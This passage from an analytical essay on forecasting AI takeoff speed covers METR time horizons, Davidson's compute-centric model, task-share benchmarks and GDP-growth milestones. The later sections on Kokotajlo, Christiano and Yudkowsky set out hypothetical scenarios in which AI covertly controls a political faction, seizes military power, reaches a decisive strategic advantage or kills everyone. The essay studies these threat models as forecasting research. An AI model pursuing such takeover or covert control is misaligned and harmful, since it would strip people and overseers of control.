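The dates span more than two and a half years, although they all refer to "month-long tasks". The calculation also treats the 40 hours as exact. If that figure were as uncertain as the one for Claude Opus 4.6, whose upper limit was five and a half times the central estimate, Astra's horizon could already have been 220 hours. In that case, AI would have passed the 50 percent level before the calculation was done.

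### What the horizon leaves out

METR's tasks mostly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that such tasks are very unlike real work and that the people METR timed on them were a small, biased sample. METR agrees with much of the first objection. It compares its human testers to new hires or freelancers, who know little about the project, and says its times probably overstate how long an expert would need.

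Data from inside AI companies suggest that the gap is large. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that AI completes 80 percent of tasks lasting about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes his adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests. Other forecasters project horizons 33 and 41 times as long from METR's chart.

A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which would take a year and a half at the current rate if AI improved at real work as fast as at METR's tasks. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied, which would make the delay longer every month. One weakness of his comparison is that researchers probably give AI harder work as it improves, which would hold down its success rate even as its abilities grew. Still, anyone estimating when AI will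 reach a level that depends on useful work inside a company has good reason to choose the later end of the range.

Judgement may be the bigger obstacle, particularly for the Superhuman AI Researcher, which has to choose which experiments to run. For its November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. However, the AI Futures Project noted in August that preliminary results from P-Zero Research put Claude Opus 5 level with human experts in research judgement. P-Zero used tasks with verifiable answers, whereas METR's staff had to judge the designs themselves. Both results could be right if models have good judgement only on tasks where someone can check the answer.

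Even a perfect measurement of the horizon would not give the date of the Automated Coder, because nobody knows what horizon it requires. In December 2025 Kokotajlo wondered whether a horizon of one month at 80 percent success would be enough, or whether it would have to be 100 years. If the horizon doubled every 3.6 months, it would take about three years to grow from one month to 100 years. The AI Futures Project doubts that any finite horizon is the right threshold, since an AI that beats humans at tasks of every length has no finite horizon. The project now gives more weight to how much AI speeds up a company's programmers, because it is less uncertain about the speed-up an Automated Coder would provide than about the horizon it would need.

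## Converting milestones into training compute and automated task share

Davidson measures the distance between two milestones by comparing the computation needed to train AI that reaches each one, rather than by task length. He counts computation in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). Better algorithms can train the same AI with fewer operations, so he converts every figure into effective compute, the number of FLOP the training would have taken with 2020 algorithms. If today's algorithms are ten times as efficient as those of 2020, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP counts as 10²⁷ FLOP of effective compute.

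The method assumes that some amount of computation, however large, would have produced AGI even with the algorithms of 2020. Anyone who thinks AGI needs a new idea that no amount of computation could replace should reject the method.

### The formula

The effective compute of the largest training run is the product of three quantities:

effective compute = dollars spent × FLOP per dollar × efficiency of algorithms

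When quantities multiply, their continuously compounded growth rates add. The *Takeoff speeds report* therefore calculates the interval as

interval = ln(*E*₂/*E*₁) / (growth of spending + growth of FLOP per dollar + growth of efficiency)

*E*₁ and *E*₂ are the effective compute that the start and end milestones require. Davidson calls the ratio between them the effective FLOP gap and usually gives it in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

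In his example, a weaker AI needs 10³⁰ FLOP and AGI needs 10³⁶, a millionfold gap. Spending grows at 30 percent a year, FLOP per dollar at 40 percent and efficiency at 40 percent, for a total of 110 percent. These rates compound continuously, so effective compute roughly triples every year (*e* to the power 1.1 is about 3). Closing the gap takes 12.6 years, which is the natural logarithm of a million (13.8) divided by 1.1. Mistaking the rates for ordinary yearly increases would give 14.8 years, because effective compute would then grow by a factor of only 2.55 a year (1.3 × 1.4 × 1.4).

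The division is easier in orders of magnitude. Davidson's slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, give three cases for the interval from 20 to 100 percent of cognitive tasks:

| Case | Gap (orders of magnitude) | Speed (orders a year) | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 3.5 | 1.3 | About 3 years |
| Aggressive | 1 | 2 | Half a year |
| Conservative | 8 | 0.5 | 16 years |

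Over the preceding decade, effective compute had grown by about one order of magnitude a year. Higher spending contributed 0.5 of that, cheaper computation 0.1 and better algorithms 0.4. Between the milestones, Davidson expected spending to contribute only 0.3 a year, because budgets and the supply of chips have limits. He expected algorithms to contribute 0.8, because AI would help with the research.

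That second assumption matters a great deal. Cotra's earlier "biological anchors" report, which Davidson built on, extrapolated past trends without assuming any such help from AI. At its rates, crossing a gap of four orders of magnitude would take 11 to 15 years.

The extreme cases also depend on small gaps being paired with high speeds. If AI crossed eight orders of magnitude at two a year, the interval would be four years instead of 16.

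### Estimating the gap

Nobody can measure the gap until both kinds of AI exist, so Davidson estimated it from indirect evidence. His median requirement for AGI was 10³⁶ FLOP, and the largest training run he knew of in July 2022 had used about 3 × 10²⁴. The gap therefore couldn't exceed 12 orders of magnitude. It was probably much smaller, because the AI of 2022 was nowhere near doing 20 percent of cognitive tasks.

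GPT-3 used roughly 300 times as much effective compute as GPT-2. Davidson guessed that two more improvements of that size would take AI from performing a fifth of language tasks to performing all of them, which suggests a gap of about five orders of magnitude in effective compute.

Comparing human and chimpanzee brains suggests a much smaller gap. A human brain has about three times as many synapses as a chimpanzee's, and an AI model three times as large takes about ten times as much computation to train, since it also needs more data. If chimpanzees couldn't do 20 percent of human cognitive tasks even after being bred for it, the gap might be as small as one order of magnitude.

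This comparison is flawed because it puts intelligence on a single scale. A calculator multiplies seven-digit numbers better than any office worker but can't do the rest of the worker's job. Davidson thinks machines may have taken over more than 80 percent of the cognitive tasks that people did in 1700, when most people farmed, using methods that came nowhere near automating the rest. AI could likewise automate more than 20 percent of tasks by being good at a few things, then need much more compute to automate the remainder.

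The difficulty of automating only part of a job suggests a small gap in training compute between the 20 percent and 100 percent milestones. If an AI can write a presentation only from a plan in a special format, somebody has to prepare the plan, and the firm may save nothing. AI might then become useful in most jobs only when it can do almost all of the work, which would put the 20 percent milestone shortly before the 100 percent one. Davidson's best guess for the gap was four orders of magnitude, and he considered anything from one to eight plausible.

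### What automated task share means

A task's weight is the money people earned while doing it in 2020, divided by all the money people earned that year. Suppose an economy has two workers. A lawyer earns $100 an hour and spends 10 hours a week drafting contracts and 30 advising clients. A clerk earns $20 an hour and spends 40 hours a week filing. Together they earn $4,800 a week. Drafting has a weight of 21 percent and filing has a weight of 17 percent, although filing takes four times as many hours.

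The year in the definition matters because people will invent new tasks after 2020, including some that AI can't do. AI could therefore automate 100 percent of the tasks on the 2020 list while people still have paid work.

Davidson also distinguishes between performing a task and fully automating it. AI can readily perform a task once firms could profitably hand it over to AI within a year. Full automation also requires enough chips to replace everyone who does the task. For example, if people write a billion emails a day, the world's AI systems must be able to write more than a billion a day of the same quality.

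Whether a shortage of chips delays full automation depends on how much compute it takes to train AGI. Davidson assumed that running one AGI takes 10¹⁶ FLOP a second with 2020's algorithms. A training run of 10³⁶ FLOP that lasts four months, or about ten million seconds, uses 10²⁹ FLOP a second. Once it ends, the same chips could run ten trillion AGIs, far more than needed to replace the world's workers. But if AGI took only 10²⁸ FLOP to train over the same four months, the chips used for training could run only 100,000 AGIs. The first AGI could then perform every cognitive task, but full automation would have to wait for more chips or better algorithms.

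The number of AGIs the world can run is also a possible milestone. Davidson likes ten billion as an end point because AI's collective abilities would then significantly exceed humanity's, since AGIs don't sleep or retire and can think faster than people. In most of his simulations, this milestone comes less than two years after the first AGI.

A forecaster can also use cognitive output, which Davidson measures as the number of human remote workers needed to produce the same value without new AI. If a firm's people and AI systems together make as much progress in a month as 1,000 people would have made without it, the firm's output is 1,000 worker equivalents. He proposes measuring how long output takes to rise from two to ten times what people would produce without AI. With this measure, forecasters don't have to credit each result to either a person or a machine, which is hard when the two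 work together.

In a simplified version of Davidson's model, automating a share *x* of tasks multiplies cognitive output by at least 1/(1 − *x*), because people can concentrate on the remaining tasks. His best guess for the maximum, with unlimited AI labour on the automated tasks, is the cube of that number. Output would therefore double when AI had automated between 21 and 50 percent of tasks, and reach ten times its level without AI at between 54 and 90 percent.

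### The Full Takeoff Model

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) replaces the constant speed with a simulation, the Full Takeoff Model. At each step, the model calculates the effective compute of the largest training run and how many tasks AI can do at that level. It then calculates how much algorithms and chips improve as a result of those AI systems, human researchers and new investment, and how much global spending on training grows. The results feed into the next step.

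Each improvement takes more work than the last. When total past spending on hardware research doubles, FLOP per dollar doubles about five times. For algorithms the figure is 1.25, half of what the image recognition data implied, because Davidson expected researchers to make slower progress on something nobody had done before. Because progress depends on total past spending, new money takes time to have an effect. If annual spending on hardware research suddenly started growing at 17 percent instead of 5, the total would take about eight years to start growing faster than 10 percent a year.

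Davidson built up his three-year median in stages:

| What the calculation includes | Interval from 20 to 100 percent |
|---|---|
| Human investment only, in a simple model | 8 years |
| Human investment only, with more of the delays and bottlenecks | 12 years |
| The above, plus AI's contribution to research and output | 5 years |
| The above, with uncertain inputs, which lowers the median gap to 3.3 orders | 4 years |
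| The above, plus the chance that AI research is easier to automate than other work | 3 years |

The simulated speed increases sharply as full automation approaches. In the median result, the efficiency of algorithms doubles every 2.9 years when full automation is ten years away, every 1.2 years when it is two years away, and about every ten weeks when it is one year away. A forecaster who applies the average speed to only the last part of the interval will therefore overestimate how long that part takes.

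The model also needs a curve that gives the effective compute required for each task share. With Davidson's best guesses, AI can do 20 percent of tasks at 10^32 FLOP and 100 percent at 10^36. The program derives the rest of the curve from those two points, which puts 5 percent at about 10^30.6 and 50 percent at about 10^33.7.

With this shortcut, raising the compute requirement for the hardest tasks can lower the requirement for easy ones. Suppose someone decides that the hardest tasks need a thousand times more compute than she thought, and raises the requirement for AGI to 10³⁹ without changing the one for 20 percent. The program stretches the whole curve, which lowers the requirement for 5 percent to 10^29.5. Investors in the simulation wake up at 6 percent, so they now wake up earlier, even though she has learned nothing about easy tasks. Entering the curve by hand would be safer for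 milestones below 20 percent.

Compute used after training can also substitute for training compute. Davidson cites an OpenAI result in which generating 100 solutions to a maths problem and picking the best helped as much as making the model 30 times larger. He thought letting AI think for longer could reduce the training compute needed for full automation by a factor of 10 to 1,000, possibly more.

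### Placing a strategic milestone on the curve

The model can date a strategic milestone only if someone says where the milestone falls on one of its scales. Nobody knows this exactly, so a forecaster should give each milestone a probability distribution over task share and then proceed as follows:

1. For a range of task shares, estimate how likely it is that AI at that level has already reached the start milestone. Do the same for the end milestone.
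2. Draw one task share for each milestone from these distributions.
3. Run the model once and note when AI reaches each of the two shares.
4. Subtract the start date from the end date, and keep the result even if it is negative.
5. Repeat this several thousand times and report the whole distribution.

Both dates must come from the same run. AI reaches every level early in a run with fast progress, so subtracting a slow run's start date from a fast run's end date could produce a meaningless negative interval.

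Here is an invented example for the interval from leaders' recognition to a decisive strategic advantage. A forecaster thinks that the AI that convinces enough leaders is equally likely to be able to automate 10, 20 or 50 percent of tasks. She thinks that the AI that confers the advantage is equally likely to be at 20, 50 or 100 percent. She uses the best-guess curve and, for simplicity, lets effective compute grow by exactly one order of magnitude a year. The possible intervals, in years, are:

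| | Advantage at 20 percent | Advantage at 50 percent | Advantage at 100 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition at 10 percent | 0.9 | 2.6 | 4.9 |
| Recognition at 20 percent | 0 | 1.7 | 4.0 |
| Recognition at 50 percent | −1.7 | 0 | 2.3 |

If the two milestones are independent, all nine results are equally likely. The average interval is 1.6 years. The advantage has a one in nine chance of coming before recognition and a two in nine chance of coming at the same time.

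The milestones may well be correlated. Perhaps AI has to be good at nearly everything before it either impresses presidents or wins wars, in which case if recognition comes late, so does the advantage. If the correlation is perfect, the only possible gaps are 0.9, 1.7 and 2.3 years, so leaders always get some warning.

The correlation could also be negative. An AI that is unusually good at hacking might confer the advantage at a low task share, while leaders who see only its modest commercial uses catch on late. With perfect negative correlation, the possible intervals are 4.9, 1.7 and −1.7 years, and the chance of no warning rises to one in three. The average interval is 1.6 years in all three versions.

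The forecaster's judgement about the end milestone affects the interval even more. In his forum post *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson expects AI to be able to do more than 60 percent of cognitive tasks, and probably more than 85 percent, before it can disempower humanity. If our forecaster agreed and moved her whole end milestone to 100 percent, the average interval would rise to 3.7 years and the shortest would be 2.3 years.

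Task share may be a poor scale for some milestones. One AI could automate 30 percent of tasks through bookkeeping, translation and customer service, and another could do so through programming and engineering. Both count the same in the model, but only the second would worry a defence ministry. A wide distribution allows for this uncertainty but can't show which kind of AI will be developed.

### Training requirements and outdated inputs

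According to Davidson, the compute needed to train AGI affects the interval more than any other input, and the size of the gap has the second-largest effect. When he lowered his median estimate of the compute requirement from about 10³⁶ to 10³¹ FLOP, the median interval fell from 2.9 years to 1.7, and the median date of full automation moved from 2043 to 2033. His personal probability of a takeoff lasting less than a year rose from about 25 percent to 40 percent.

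A lower compute requirement for AGI shortens the interval in two ways. It leaves less room for a gap between the milestones, since the start milestone must lie between existing AI and AGI. AI also reaches the start milestone while the largest training run still uses a small share of the world's chips. A company could then multiply its training compute a hundredfold by buying most of a chipmaker's output for a year, and cross a small gap almost at once.

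Several of the inputs from 2022 and 2023 are out of date, including the size of the largest training run, which was 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in July 2022. If training compute kept growing by 0.6 orders of magnitude a year, the rate Davidson's slides give for the previous decade, the largest run would have reached about 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP by July 2026, before accounting for better algorithms. That is an extrapolation, but the 2022 figure is clearly no longer a sensible starting point.

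Davidson's simulations also redrew their inputs whenever these implied that AI could already automate more than 1 percent of the economy's tasks or 5 percent of research and development. That check was sensible in 2023, but it is hard to defend now that OpenAI has judged that one of its released models reached the company's High level for AI self-improvement. Anyone who runs the simulations today should raise both limits.

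According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), corporate investment in AI also more than doubled worldwide in 2025, well before the model's approximate wake-up date of 2034.

Early spending may lengthen the interval between milestones. In 2022 Davidson thought the share of the world's computation going into the largest training run could still grow by three or four orders of magnitude. Any of that growth that companies use before AI reaches 20 percent of tasks is unavailable afterwards. The investment boom may therefore have made both milestones arrive sooner while leaving more time between them than the original model would predict for the same AGI requirement.

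### What share of tasks can AI do now?

Davidson warned in 2023 that task share would be hard to measure. Several benchmarks now come closer to measuring it than anything available to him then, but their results differ widely.

AI scores highest on GDPval, a benchmark from OpenAI. *GDPVAL* (Arora, 2025) describes it as a set of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP, and discusses a 70.9 percent win rate for AI against industry professionals.

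The Remote Labor Index tests AI on 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including software, architecture and video animation, which took professionals more than 6,000 hours, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. The AI has to complete each project from start to finish. Human evaluators compare its work with a paid professional's, and the automation rate is the share of projects in which the AI's work is at least as good, as the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains. The best rate in the original paper, *Remote Labor Index*, was 2.5 percent. Eight months later it had risen to 16 percent, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*.

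Task size explains part of the difference. Scale AI, which helped create the Remote Labor Index, puts the median project at about 11.5 hours. A long project contains many steps, and one bad step can ruin it. If an AI matched a professional 71 percent of the time on each of five independent steps, it would match the professional on all five only about 18 percent of the time. So the same AI could score about 70 percent on one benchmark and about 16 percent on the other. The fields also differ, since many of the freelance projects involve 3D models, audio or video.

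Neither score is a task share in Davidson's sense. A win rate of 70.9 percent could mean that AI always wins on 70.9 percent of tasks, or that it wins 70.9 percent of the time on every task. In the first case, a firm could hand over most of the work, but in the second, it would have to check everything.

The Remote Labor Index counts projects equally, whereas Davidson weights tasks by pay. The projects are worth $144,000 in total, an average of $600 each, but the median is only $200, so a few expensive projects make up much of that value. If AI completed 16 percent of the projects, or about 38, and each was worth $200, it would have done about 5 percent of the work by value.

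Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed both benchmarks and a third, APEX-Agents. They expect progress on all three to correlate with real usefulness, but think the tasks are too well defined and self-contained for high scores to show that AI could take over whole digital professions. The benchmarks also leave out most of the thinking that people do in physical jobs, which Davidson's measure includes.

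Newer models don't always do better. On Artificial Analysis's (2026) adaptation of GDPval, GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 Elo points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol, which by the usual Elo formula means Astra would win about 44 percent of comparisons between the two. Astra took 24 turns per task and Sol took 45, so Astra may have scored lower because it did less work on each task. Ranking models against one another also doesn't measure what share of tasks any of them could take over from people.

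The Anthropic Economic Index sorts people's conversations with Claude by the kind of work involved, which shows where people already use AI rather than which tasks it can do well. People use AI for tasks it does badly and haven't yet tried it on some that it could do well. Stanford HAI puts the adoption of generative AI at close to 53 percent of the population, but this is an even cruder measure because it counts someone who asks for a recipe once a month the same as a programmer who uses AI all day.

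There is better evidence about the shape of the curve than about AI's current position on it. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) used more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers to measure AI's performance on over 6,000 tasks. It found that AI mostly improves gradually across many tasks at once and seldom leaps ahead on a few. This supports Davidson's decision to let task share rise smoothly with compute. However, the study covers only text-based tasks that language models can attempt, so it can't rule out a sudden jump, or a long delay, in automation elsewhere in the economy.

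To measure the automated task share directly, researchers would sample tasks at random from the whole economy, weighted by what people earned from them in 2020, and check whether firms could profitably hand each one to AI within a year. None of these sources does that. A reader who trusts GDPval could conclude that AI passed 20 percent, the start of Davidson's main interval, before December 2025, while one who trusts the Remote Labor Index would conclude that AI was still below 20 percent when the best score on that index was 16 percent.

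## Converting milestones into GDP growth

Davidson's GDP-based interval runs from when gross world product, the world's total economic output, grows by 5 percent a year to when it grows by 20 percent a year. It uses economic output figures, which governments have collected for decades, whereas no statistical office publishes the share of tasks that have been automated.

Davidson chose 5 percent in the *Takeoff speeds report* because it is well above the recent growth rate of about 3 percent, so he would take it as a good sign that something extraordinary was happening. By his figures, world output last grew by more than 5 percent in a single year in 2006, and last averaged more than 5 percent over five years in 1974. He chose 20 percent because he expects people to struggle to keep up with developments at that rate. An economy doubles in about 14 years at 5 percent annual growth and in less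 than four years at 20 percent.

Davidson counts growth only if advances in technology are its main cause. This excludes recovery from a war or disaster, such as the jump in output in 2021 as economies reopened after the pandemic. He expects growth to stay steady or slow down unless advanced AI, or a rare breakthrough of similar size in a field such as biotechnology, speeds it up. If growth accelerates and no other cause is apparent, he would credit AI with the vast majority of the acceleration.

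His alternative start milestone, AI that adds about $5 trillion a year to world output, is an amount, so the growth rate it implies depends on how quickly AI's contribution builds up. World output is roughly $120 trillion, so $5 trillion is about 4 percent. If the contribution built up evenly over ten years, it would add only about 0.4 percentage points to growth each year, and the economy could reach the milestone without ever growing 5 percent in a year. If it all came in a single year, growth would jump from 3 percent to about 7 percent. Dating the milestone also requires an estimate of what output would have been without AI, which official statistics don't provide.

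### Christiano's doubling test

Christiano proposed in February 2018 that takeoff be called slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. AI Impacts looked for historical precedents and also quotes his more general version, in which an eight-year doubling comes before a two-year doubling, and so on.

For this test to tell takeoffs apart, "before" must mean that the four-year interval ends before the one-year interval begins. If the four-year interval only had to end no later than the one-year interval, every takeoff would pass, because output that doubles in one year has also at least doubled over the four years that end on the same day.

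Two hypothetical paths show how the test compares with Davidson's interval. Growth starts at 3 percent a year on both, and the growth rate doubles every two years on the first path and every six months on the second. Going from 5 to 20 percent takes two doublings of the rate, so Davidson's interval is four years on the first path and one year on the second.

Christiano's test takes more work. Let *T* be the number of years in which the growth rate doubles. Output doubles over an interval that starts in year *s* and lasts *n* years when

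0.03 × (*T*/ln 2) × 2^(*s*/*T*) × (2^(*n*/*T*) − 1) = ln 2

The left side adds up all the growth during the interval, at continuously compounded rates. The right side, about 0.693, is the amount of growth that doubles output. For a one-year doubling on the first path, *T* is 2 and *n* is 1. The equation then requires 2^(*s*/2) to be about 19.3, which puts the start of the interval at year 8.5. The other dates come from the same equation:

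| | Growth rate doubles every two years | Growth rate doubles every six months |
|---|---|---|
| Growth passes 5 percent | Year 1.5 | Year 0.4 |
| Growth passes 20 percent | Year 5.5 | Year 1.4 |
| Davidson's interval | 4 years | 1 year |
| First four-year doubling | Year 2.8 to year 6.8 | Year −1.5 to year 2.5 |
| First one-year doubling | Year 8.5 to year 9.5 | Year 1.7 to year 2.7 |
| Christiano's test | Slow | Fast |

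On the first path, the four-year doubling ends well before the one-year doubling begins. On the second path, the two overlap by most of a year. The four-year interval on that path begins before year 0, but assuming steady 3 percent growth in those earlier years gives almost the same dates.

For paths of this shape, the result of Christiano's test depends on whether Davidson's interval is longer than about 2.1 years, which is its length when the growth rate doubles about every 12.7 months.

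For growth curves of other shapes, the two measures can give opposite results. Suppose growth jumps from 3 to 20 percent within a month and stays there for five years. Davidson's interval is under a month, but the takeoff is slow by Christiano's test because output doubles within four years and no one-year doubling has occurred. Now suppose growth rises slowly to 10 percent over several decades and then jumps to 100 percent. Davidson's interval could last for 20 years, but the takeoff is fast by Christiano's test because output rises by only about half in four years at 10 percent growth.

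### Ratios between doublings

The test is based on a more general measure, the ratio between one doubling time and the next. If output doubles in 24 years, then in 8, then in 2 and then in 1, the ratios are 3, 4 and 2. Christiano's best guess in 2017 was that the ratios would be about 2. Davidson calls a takeoff fast if the ratios are 4 or more and slow if they are 2 or less.

Davidson's best guess was a couple of ratios of 3 or 4, followed by ratios slightly below 2. He put the chance of a ratio above 8 at more than 20 percent, and thought it plausible that every ratio would be below 2.

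Davidson compared these guesses with the historical ratios between successive doubling times of world output. The doubling time fell from 539 years around 1500 to 223 around 1820, 83 around 1870 and 33 around 1913, so each ratio in that period was between 2 and 3. Every ratio since 1913 has been below 2. One was below 1, because the doubling time rose from 15 years in 1977 to 23 in 2000, before falling to 19 by 2019. Davidson notes that AI Impacts found a plausible ratio above 4 around the agricultural revolution, although estimates of output that long ago are very uncertain. A ratio of 4 would therefore be larger than any in the industrial era but perhaps not unprecedented.

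Unlike Davidson's interval, a ratio doesn't give a length of time. The ratio is the same whether the doubling time falls from 40 years to 20 or from two years to one.

A constant ratio also can't last. If the doubling time halved after every doubling, starting from 19 years, the next doublings would take 9.5 years, 4.75 years, 2.4 years and so on. All these later doublings would fit into 19 years, and output would become infinite. In an earlier report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson listed this implausible result among the objections to explosive growth. He also discussed the objections that no part of the economy has grown explosively so far, and that income per person has grown at a steady rate for 80 years while the number of researchers grew exponentially. He found some of the objections partly convincing but still concluded that advanced AI could plausibly cause explosive growth. He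 thought stagnation was highly plausible too.

### Could takeover come before faster growth?

Kokotajlo thinks that economic growth is overrated as a measure of AI timelines and takeoff speed. He argues that faster growth and the point of no return would both be effects of what AI can do, but the abilities that will speed up growth may differ from those that bring the point of no return, and so may the delays before each effect. Anyone who expects the two to happen together has to explain why both the abilities and the delays should match. He compares predicting AI from GDP trends to predicting fossil fuel use from the temperature record.

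In one of his scenarios, AI takes political or military power before it changes the economy. To speed up world growth, AI must be cheaper than the many workers it replaces, and companies must design products, build factories and compete with established firms. Controlling a political faction from behind the scenes might take only one very capable AI, even if it cost a million dollars a day to run. Wars can also be quicker than economic change, as when Cortés conquered Mexico in two years.

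In a second scenario, rival superpowers keep most of their best AI research off the market, so technology that could accelerate growth isn't for sale. In a third, AI improves research tools so quickly that each invention is out of date before it has spread. A later invention brings the point of no return before the first ones have raised growth above 3 percent.

Kokotajlo says that these scenarios aren't conclusive, and that the point of no return could also come years after growth accelerates. The scenarios still show how a GDP test could misclassify a takeoff. He imagines a world in which everyone has worried about AI for years and many smaller failures have served as warnings, but slow adoption has kept growth at 3 percent. Growth then jumps to 300 percent without stopping at 30 percent. This takeoff would count as fast under Christiano's test, although people had years to prepare.

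One objection is that AI can be economically useful in many more ways than it can bring about a point of no return, so GDP growth should accelerate somewhat first. Kokotajlo replies that to accelerate growth, AI would have to automate an unusually large share of human tasks, perhaps 30 percent. By then, he thinks, it may also have automated enough to open at least one route to the point of no return. This reply depends heavily on which tasks AI automates first. AI that automated 30 percent of tasks would be less able to take over if those tasks were bookkeeping and translation than if they included hacking and persuasion.

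He also appeals to history. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world growth didn't really pick up until around 1850. A commenter on the forum version, *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, disputes this example, arguing that growth was already extraordinary by 1700, at least in Britain. Britain's population was growing by 0.14 percent a year, which doubles a population in 500 years. If humanity had grown at that rate from 5000 BC to AD 1000, its population would have multiplied about 4,000 times, but standard estimates are closer to 50 times.

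Kokotajlo partly accepted this. He agreed that GDP in the most advanced countries is a better measure than world output, because growth will probably accelerate there first. He also came to see the industrial revolution as weaker evidence for a gap between growth and the point of no return.

### Christiano's reply and Yudkowsky's answer

Christiano expects growth to come before incredibly powerful AI because he thinks somebody will first build AI that is merely very powerful, which would already transform the economy. Investors would have strong reasons to fund this weaker AI. If a company could raise enough money to train an AI capable of taking over the world, someone could have raised half as much six months earlier to train an AI that would earn enormous profits in the meantime.

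A reply to *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, the post that divides the economy into an AI part and everything else, calculates what this view requires. Suppose AI can fully substitute for people, so that total output is AI output plus human output, and AI output triples every year. The first one-year doubling happens when AI output grows from one to three times human output, because the total then rises from 2 to 4 times human output. Four years before that doubling starts, AI output is only 1/81 of human output, so the total rises from 1.01 to 2 over those four years. That is almost a doubling, and ordinary growth in human output supplies the rest, so the takeoff counts as slow by Christiano's test.

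If AI output instead grew tenfold every year, the first one-year doubling of total output would start when AI was producing only an eighth as much as people. Total output would have risen by about 12 percent over the previous four years, plus ordinary growth, so the takeoff would count as fast under the test. In this simple model, whether a takeoff counts as fast depends on whether AI output more than triples each year.

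Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects a much more sudden takeoff, disagrees that a slightly weaker AI would have only a slightly smaller effect. Chimpanzees have most of what makes a human brain work, but they have less than a tenth of humanity's effect on the planet. The first nuclear reactor could almost sustain a chain reaction an hour before it did, but at that point it produced very little energy. He thinks some AI system will cross a similar threshold, and that the systems just below the threshold won't have transformed anything.

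He also thinks that rules and institutions would stop weaker AI from raising growth much. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day makes little difference if approval takes years, and an AI that could build houses cheaply would still need planning permission. He expects growth to stay near its usual rate until an AI powerful enough to ignore these obstacles kills everyone.

Christiano thinks it unlikely that every country would block AI from making factories, solar panels, robots and mining equipment. This is a good reply to the argument about regulation, because one large permissive country could grow fast and pressure the others. It is a weaker reply to the argument about thresholds, which is about the technology itself.

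Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding a bet that would settle their disagreement about takeoff speed. Christiano considered it very likely that world output would grow by 10 percent in some year before a catastrophe. Yudkowsky said that 10 percent growth clearly caused by widespread AI would look like Christiano's forecast coming true, but he didn't think his own view ruled it out. Normal growth would support Yudkowsky only if a sudden takeoff followed, and by then nobody might be alive to collect on the bet. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an account of the debate, reports that Christiano gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

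### Why output lags behind capability

Even people who expect AI to accelerate growth eventually have reasons to expect a delay.

Physical capital is one reason GDP can grow more slowly than AI capability. An AI can design a house in seconds, but somebody still needs timber, land and machinery to build it. Davidson points out that increasing the number of AGIs from 100 billion to a trillion might raise GDP by much less than a factor of two. More thinking adds little when an economy is short of the equipment and materials needed to do it or act on it.

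Tasks that AI can't do have a similar effect. Suppose people spend half their money on goods that AI makes ten times cheaper and half on goods it doesn't affect, and they want to keep consuming both in the same proportions. The original basket now costs 55 percent of what it did, so the same resources can produce about 1.8 times as much. If AI made the first group of goods 10,000 times cheaper instead, the same resources could produce only twice as much. That further thousandfold improvement would raise output by about 10 percent, because the unaffected goods would already account for about 91 percent of the cost.

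Adoption also takes time. Firms have to retrain staff and reorganise their work before AI makes them more productive. Official statistics record much of this effort as a cost, so measured productivity can fall at first. Regulation can also keep AI out of medicine, law or construction for years after AI could do the work.

Publication adds a further delay, which matters most if takeoff is fast. If the second path in the table begins on 1 January, output grows by 6.7 percent over the first calendar year, although by December it is growing at a rate of 12 percent. The first annual figure above 5 percent appears in mid-April, when the International Monetary Fund (IMF) publishes its spring figures. Growth is by then running at about 18 percent, and it passes 20 percent in the middle of May. A government that waited for the annual figure would not learn that the interval had begun until about a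 month before it ended. Quarterly figures would give an earlier warning, but they are noisier and statisticians often revise them.

### What GATE adds

GATE, Epoch AI's model of AI investment and growth, includes some of these obstacles. The model has three parts (*GATE*, 2025). The first calculates how much effective compute the world gets from spending on chips, data centres and research. The second calculates how many tasks AI can do with that compute and how many "digital workers" are available for each. The third combines AI with human labour and capital to produce output, some of which pays for more AI.

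GATE differs from Davidson's model mainly in how investment grows. Davidson guessed how fast spending would rise after investors recognize AI's potential. In GATE, an imaginary planner chooses how much to save and invest to maximize people's consumption over time, giving less weight to later consumption. The planner therefore invests more when automation raises the return on investment. Faster growth funds more investment, which leads to more automation and can accelerate growth again.

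Several features restrain this loop. Expanding capital or computing power quickly costs extra. Users can include a fixed input, such as land or natural resources, which becomes a bottleneck as everything else grows. They can also choose what happens to workers whose tasks AI takes over. At one extreme, these workers all move to tasks that AI can't yet do, and at the other, they leave the workforce permanently. If they leave, fewer people remain to do the other tasks, which makes those tasks a tighter bottleneck.

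To convert a milestone into GDP growth, a forecaster could run GATE under many settings and record when growth passes 5 and 20 percent. The start date would need two corrections. GATE leaves out productivity improvements unrelated to AI, so its total growth is too low and would reach 5 percent too late. But the planner in the basic version knows the future and invests for everyone's benefit. Real investors are uncertain and can't capture all the benefits of research, so they would probably invest less, and growth would accelerate later than in the model. Optional settings account for the uncertainty and the uncaptured benefits.

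GATE also doesn't distinguish manual tasks from cognitive ones. If robots lag several years behind AI that works on a computer, growth could pass 5 percent as office work is automated and then level off well below 20 percent. The model wouldn't include that pause, which could be most of the time between the two milestones.

### Is 5 percent growth near?

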